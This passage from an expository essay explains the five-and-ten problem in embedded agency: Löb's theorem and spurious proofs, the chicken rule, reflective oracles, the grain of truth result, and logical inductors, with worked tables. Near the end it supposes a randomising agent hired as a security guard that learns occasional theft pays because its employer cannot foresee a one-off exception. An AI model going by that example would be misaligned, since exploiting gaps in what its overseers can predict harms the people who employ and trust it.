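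In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent takes the $5, both halves of P are true, the second because its condition is false. If the agent takes the $10, P is false. A proof of P would make the agent take the $5, and P would be true; without a proof, the agent would take the $10, and P would be false. A theorem about proofs rules out one of these outcomes, although both look consistent, as they did for COMPLIANT.

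### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof", resembles CONTRARY. The logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that amounts to "this sentence has a proof". According to an article in the journal Inference, Löb proved his theorem to answer Henkin's question.

Let T be a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, and can therefore prove facts about programs and about its own proofs. Write □X for "X has a proof in T", and read the arrow as "if ..., then ...". The theorem is:

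*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

By the theorem, T can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. This is surprising because, if everything T proves is true, then □P → P is true for every P. T proves □H → H for Henkin's sentence H because of the way H is built, so T also proves H.

Löb's argument needs three facts about provability:

- **(a)** If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because T can check the proof.
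- **(b)** T proves that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then Y has one.
- **(c)** T proves □X → □□X, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. A construction like Kleene's gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. Informally, S amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P".
3. T therefore proves S → (□S → P). By (a), T proves that this implication has a proof, and by using (b) twice, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
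4. By (c), T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 3, this gives □S → □P.
5. Together with step 1, this gives □S → P.
6. By step 2, the sentence in step 5 is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
7. By (a), T proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves P.

If P is the false sentence "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T has no proof of 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which will matter for the rule that protects the agent.

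### How the agent comes to take the $5

If P has a proof and the search covers it, the agent finds a suitable proof and takes the $5. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half, "if I take the $10, I get nothing", is also true because the agent does not take the $10. This reasoning uses only the texts of the two programs, so T can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

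Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. A longer search doesn't help, since it would find the same proof. Checking the proof doesn't help either, because it contains no logical error. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives proofs from another program and acts only on valid ones. That program, if malicious, can still give the agent a spurious proof.

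The argument has one gap, which is that the agent's search has a length limit but Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for systems with limited resources. His work also shows that proofs that make themselves true are not always harmful. He used the bounded theorem to show that programs able to prove things about each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

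The example is also slightly rigged, because a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant consider another agent that searches for a proof of any pair of payoffs, shortest proofs first, and takes whichever bill the proof shows to be better. In this simple world, it takes the $10. But if WORLD were a long program that did the same thing in a complicated way, the proof of the real payoffs would be long too, and the agent would first find the spurious proof, which would still be short.

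An agent that knows its program text perfectly still can't be sure that its hardware will carry it out. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because the probability of going right is above 0, the agent can divide by it to calculate what to expect if it goes right. But damaged circuits would have many other bad effects, so the result reflects the broken hardware rather than the path. The agent therefore expects going right to end badly, and goes left for that reason.

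### Taking the action you prove you won't take

A simple rule blocks the spurious proof. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take the $5 or that it won't take the $10. If it finds one, it immediately does what it has just proved it won't do. A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this the "chicken rule". It works for the following reason:

1. Suppose that the search for payoffs would find a proof that leads the agent to take the $5. In that proof x is larger than y, so y can't be 10.
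2. WORLD's text provides a short proof that taking the $10 pays 10.
3. Together, these prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, since the payoff can't be both y and 10.
4. If the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, it finds this one, and the rule makes the agent take the $10.
5. T can follow the agent's steps and prove that it takes the $10. This contradicts step 3, so T would be inconsistent.

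If T is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. The rule makes the agent a kind of CONTRARY that acts against only its own proofs.

The drawback is that the agent can't prove what it is about to do. Anyone who trusts T can follow the argument above and conclude that the agent will take the $10. The agent can't reach this conclusion within T, because T can't prove its own consistency. If the agent wanted to plan how to spend the $10 before taking it, it would have to plan without a proof that it will have the money.

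The rule would also be dangerous if T were inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "I will not drop the anvil on my computer", and the rule would then make the agent drop it.

### An oracle that can answer at random

The agent with the rule avoids trouble by not knowing what it will choose. Another approach lets programs query a predictor about themselves but changes what counts as a correct answer. CONTRARY defeats any predictor that always gives the same answer to the same question. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a predictor that sometimes answers at random.

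An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's question in a single step. Here, each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability above a given number p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every M that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, it always answers "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

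A new version of CONTRARY can ask this oracle about itself:

```
program CONTRARY-2:
    ask the oracle: "Does CONTRARY-2 output 1 with probability above 1/2?"
    if the answer is "yes": print 0
    else: print 1
```

If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q:

| Probability of "yes" (q) | Probability that the program prints 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
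|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always "no" | no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always "no" | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always "yes" | no |
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" | no |

The only consistent value is one half. If the threshold in the program's query were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0.3, and the program would print 1 with probability 0.7.

The answer is a fair coin toss, so it gives CONTRARY-2 no useful prediction. But another program that queries whether the probability is above 0.49 is certain to get "yes", and it is certain to get "no" for 0.51. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find a probability to within about a thousandth. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the random answers block the diagonal argument by preventing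 a program from finding the exact value.

The oracle handles COMPLIANT less well. This program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does what the answer predicts. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent for q, and different reflective oracles can use different values, so being reflective doesn't determine the answer.

A program like LOOP, which never outputs anything, has no probabilities for the oracle to compare. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to such programs by requiring the oracle to answer "no" only when M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. The oracle can then give either answer about LOOP, so although it answers in one step, the answer carries no information.

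### Choosing with one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent. In their example the agent chooses between $20 and $15, but the method works in the same way for $10 and $5. Somebody gives the agent a program that works out what would happen if its output signal were "take the $10", and what would happen if it were "take the $5". Suppose that $10 has a value of 1 and $5 a value of 0.5. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

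```
(value of taking the $10 − value of taking the $5 + 1) / 2 = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
```

The agent then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is "yes", so the agent takes the $10. If the two actions had equal values, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle could give either answer, but the agent would do equally well either way.

The method also works when the result depends on other agents that use the oracle. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If each tried to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program would finish. With the oracle, Alice in effect asks whether Bob plays heads with probability above one half, and plays heads if the answer is "yes". Bob asks the same about Alice, and plays tails if the answer is "yes". Their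 strategies are consistent only if both play heads half the time. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

This agent takes the $10, but the program it receives already treats the result as a function of its output signal, so someone else has done the hardest part of the five-and-ten problem for it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work is in separating the agent from the rest of the world, which leaves a hole where the agent goes, and that an agent inside the world can't observe where that hole is.

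### Why a reflective oracle exists

A graph for CONTRARY-2 shows why there is always a consistent set of answers. The horizontal axis is q, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability of "yes" that the rules require for that q. The graph is at height 1 when q is below one half and at height 0 when q is above it. At exactly one half, the rules permit every probability from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The oracle is consistent where the required probability equals q, which is where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. They meet in the middle of the vertical line. If the oracle could not answer at random, the graph would have a gap there, and the diagonal would pass through it.

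Fallenstein and colleagues' proof does this for all programs and questions together. It uses infinite tables, each listing the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to each question and every program's probability of outputting 1. Given any such table, two rules determine which new tables are acceptable: the oracle's answers must fit the programs' probabilities, and each program's probability must fit its next step. For example, if a program's next step is to consult the oracle, its probability of outputting 1 is the average of its probabilities after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how likely each answer is.

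A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own acceptable successors, so the proof has to show that such a table, called a fixed point, exists. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees this. The theorem applies because every table has at least one acceptable successor, any mixture of two acceptable successors is also acceptable, and the rule has no gaps like the one in the graph.

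### Computable only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities. If one could, somebody could write a program that computes how likely the oracle is to answer "yes" when asked whether that same program prints 1. The program could then print 0 if "yes" is the likelier answer and 1 otherwise. Because it neither tosses coins nor queries the oracle, its output is certain, and the oracle would have to predict it with certainty. But the program, like CONTRARY, would do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

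Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracles are nevertheless *computable in the limit*. This means a program can produce estimates that approach the right value, though nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is. The halting problem is also computable in the limit. A program can first answer "runs forever", then simulate the program in question and change its answer if the simulation stops.

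Their method numbers all the possible questions and builds the oracle in stages:

1. At stage k, choose a probability of "yes" for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k.
2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, and check whether anything they do breaks the oracle's rules. This takes a limited time.
3. If the choices pass, extend them to stage k + 1 by adding a question and refining the earlier probabilities. If no extension passes, go back and change an earlier choice.

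Each stage has finitely many options, so the method returns to any given stage only finitely often. It can't run out of options altogether, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every check. The choices for each stage therefore eventually stop changing, and these final choices approach a reflective oracle as the stages progress. The method is far too slow to be practical, since stage 10 alone has 1,025 possible values for each of ten questions, or more than 10^30 combinations.

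Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem. Suppose program A outputs 1 if program B halts, and we ask the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the oracle answers "no", we can conclude that B never halts, but we can't conclude anything from a "yes", because the oracle may also give that answer about a program that runs forever.

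### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, and giving it a halting oracle wouldn't change that. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines but can't in general predict other machines with the same oracle. A reflective oracle, by contrast, answers questions about machines that use it. According to MIRI, a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider hypotheses about itself and about copies of itself.

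Leike and colleagues used this to solve the *grain of truth problem*. The problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, if each agent expects the others to use strategies from the class, each agent also chooses its own strategy from it. Their class includes every computable strategy. But an agent may still act badly even if it gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use.

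In their example, two such agents repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing the game. Alice repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads, so Bob wins a third of the time. He could win every round by learning Alice's pattern. But his starting beliefs make it very likely that if he ever plays tails, he will get nothing from then on, so he never plays tails and never tests this belief. The spurious proof that the $10 pays nothing has the same effect.

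Agents can avoid this by *Thompson sampling*, which means choosing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents with access to the oracle come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know which game they are playing.

In these results, each agent predicts an environment that contains the other agents but not itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each agent instead predicts a *universe*, which includes both its own way of acting and everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent predicts its own next action and percept, and it has to learn about itself from its actions. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones.

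The main result is that, with a reflective oracle, these agents satisfy the grain of truth condition, which means that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, containing the agent itself and any others like it. Each agent's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities, even when the agents are predicting one another.

But no ordinary program can compute these predictions. The argument that no program can compute AIXI's predictions applies to any predictor that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. A program can at best approximate such predictions. Wyeth and colleagues note that one can choose the oracle so that the probabilities it assigns to programs' outputs are computable in the limit.

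Predicting its own actions changes how such an agent chooses. Suppose that two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent betrays** | 5 | 1 |

The agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. If it assigns probability r to the copy making the same choice, it expects a payoff of 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from betraying, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would betray, because they consider only what their action causes, and it doesn't cause the copy's choice. Both kinds of agent can use the same oracle, so the oracle doesn't determine how an agent should choose.

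Self-prediction also does not remove the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. The predictions converge for what actually happens, but not for what would have happened after an action the agent never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as possible *according to its own beliefs*. An agent could meet this condition and still always take the $5, because it believes that only a damaged circuit would make it take the $10.

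### A market in mathematical sentences

A reflective oracle gives its answers in one step, but a real program often knows its own text before it has worked out what follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this kind of uncertainty, using the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any other mathematical truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally sure of both. By the same rule, a perfect reasoner that knew its own text would have to be certain of its own action.

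Garrabrant and colleagues instead describe a program that gives each sentence a probability every day and improves it over time. They treat the probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, another program slowly produces proofs. The first program is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader who can afford only limited losses could make unlimited profits by trading at its prices. (An efficient trader is one whose calculations for day n take a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

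*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this makes the prices sensible. If prices didn't reflect a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to exploit the market. For example, about one digit of π in ten is a 7. If shares in "the nth digit is a 7" kept selling for 5 cents, a trader who bought them all would double their money on average. The price for late digits therefore approaches 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to work out the digits themselves.

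A logical inductor also sets prices for sentences about its own prices. Let L be the sentence "the price of L on day n is below 50 cents", with a new L for each day:

| Price of L on day n | Is L true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | yes | buy | 70 cents |
| 49 cents | yes | buy | 51 cents |
| 51 cents | no | sell | 51 cents |
| 70 cents | no | sell | 70 cents |

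A trader could make unlimited profits by buying whenever the price was 49 cents or less, if that happened on infinitely many days, or by selling whenever it was 51 cents or more, if that happened on infinitely many days. So from some day on, the price stays between 49 and 51 cents. The same reasoning applies to any narrower range around 50 cents, so the price approaches 50 cents.

A trader that bought at 49.99 cents would still make about 50 cents per share. The logical inductor can prevent this because a trader's orders have to change gradually with the price. A trader that buys one share at 49.9 cents and sells one at 50.1 cents must order nothing at some price in between, and the logical inductor can set that price. Finding a price at which the traders can't gain is another search for a fixed point. Later traders can react to smaller differences, which forces the price closer to 50 cents,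 but none can react to every difference.

A logical inductor therefore learns that its price for L is very close to 50 cents. Shares in "the price of L on day n is between 49 and 51 cents" eventually cost almost $1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying them. The inductor doesn't learn on day n which side of 50 cents the price is on. Once the day is over, it can calculate the old price, and its price for that day's L moves towards $1 or $0. Like Breuer's measuring device, it can determine its past state more exactly than its present one.

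### Taking the $5 once in a while

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor does not make decisions. If an agent used one to choose between the bills and never took the $10, no trader could win or lose money by betting on what taking the $10 would have paid, so traders would have no incentive to correct a wrong price for that bet.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It takes the $5 if its price for "I take the $10 today" is above 99 cents, and otherwise it takes the $10. The quoted sentence works like L with 99 cents in place of 50, so its price approaches 99 cents. The agent can't take the $10 every day from some point on, because a trader could then buy a share each day for about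 99 cents and collect $1. On average the agent should take the $5 about one day in a hundred, which costs it about 5 cents a day but gives it repeated evidence of what the $5 pays.

Trying actions at random can mislead the agent as well as lose it money, because it only shows what happens when an action is unexpected. That may differ from what happens when others expect it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer couldn't foresee a single random theft and might not punish a rare exception, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it.

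### What could answer the questions

The repairs give different guarantees about the questions an agent can ask about itself:

| Repair | Which questions get an answer | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search with the chicken rule | All, after a limited search, but often only "no proof found" | A proof is reliable if the formal system is sound |
| Reflective oracle | All, in one step, including questions about programs that never stop | Reliable for programs that stop, except when the probability is exactly p |
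| Logical inductor | All, with a new price each day | An estimate that improves, with no useful limit on how long this takes |

An ordinary computer can run the proof search and, with enough time and memory, a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources and their proofs give poor bounds on how soon the prices become good.

A computer can also act as a reflective oracle for a small group of programs. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite list of questions about programs that query the oracle only with questions from the same list, and only a limited number of times. They show that the consistent answers then correspond to a Nash equilibrium of a certain game. A computer can calculate a good approximation to the equilibrium and answer with the right probabilities. For CONTRARY-2, it can do this by flipping a fair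 coin.

The coin tosses must be independent. If Alice and Bob both got their answers from the same toss, each would still play heads half the time, but their coins would always differ and Alice would always lose. A laptop could use electrical noise in its circuits to make separate tosses, so these programs would depend on a physical property of their host that isn't in their text.

No known physical process could give the oracle's answers for every program. A computer with a source of random bits couldn't, because if a program that uses random bits always finishes, another program can calculate the probability of each of its outputs to any precision, and the oracle's probabilities aren't computable. If physics can't do more than such a computer, the most a host can provide is the series of estimates that Leike and colleagues describe. An agent that has to choose a bill by noon would have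 to use its latest estimate, without knowing whether that estimate would later change.
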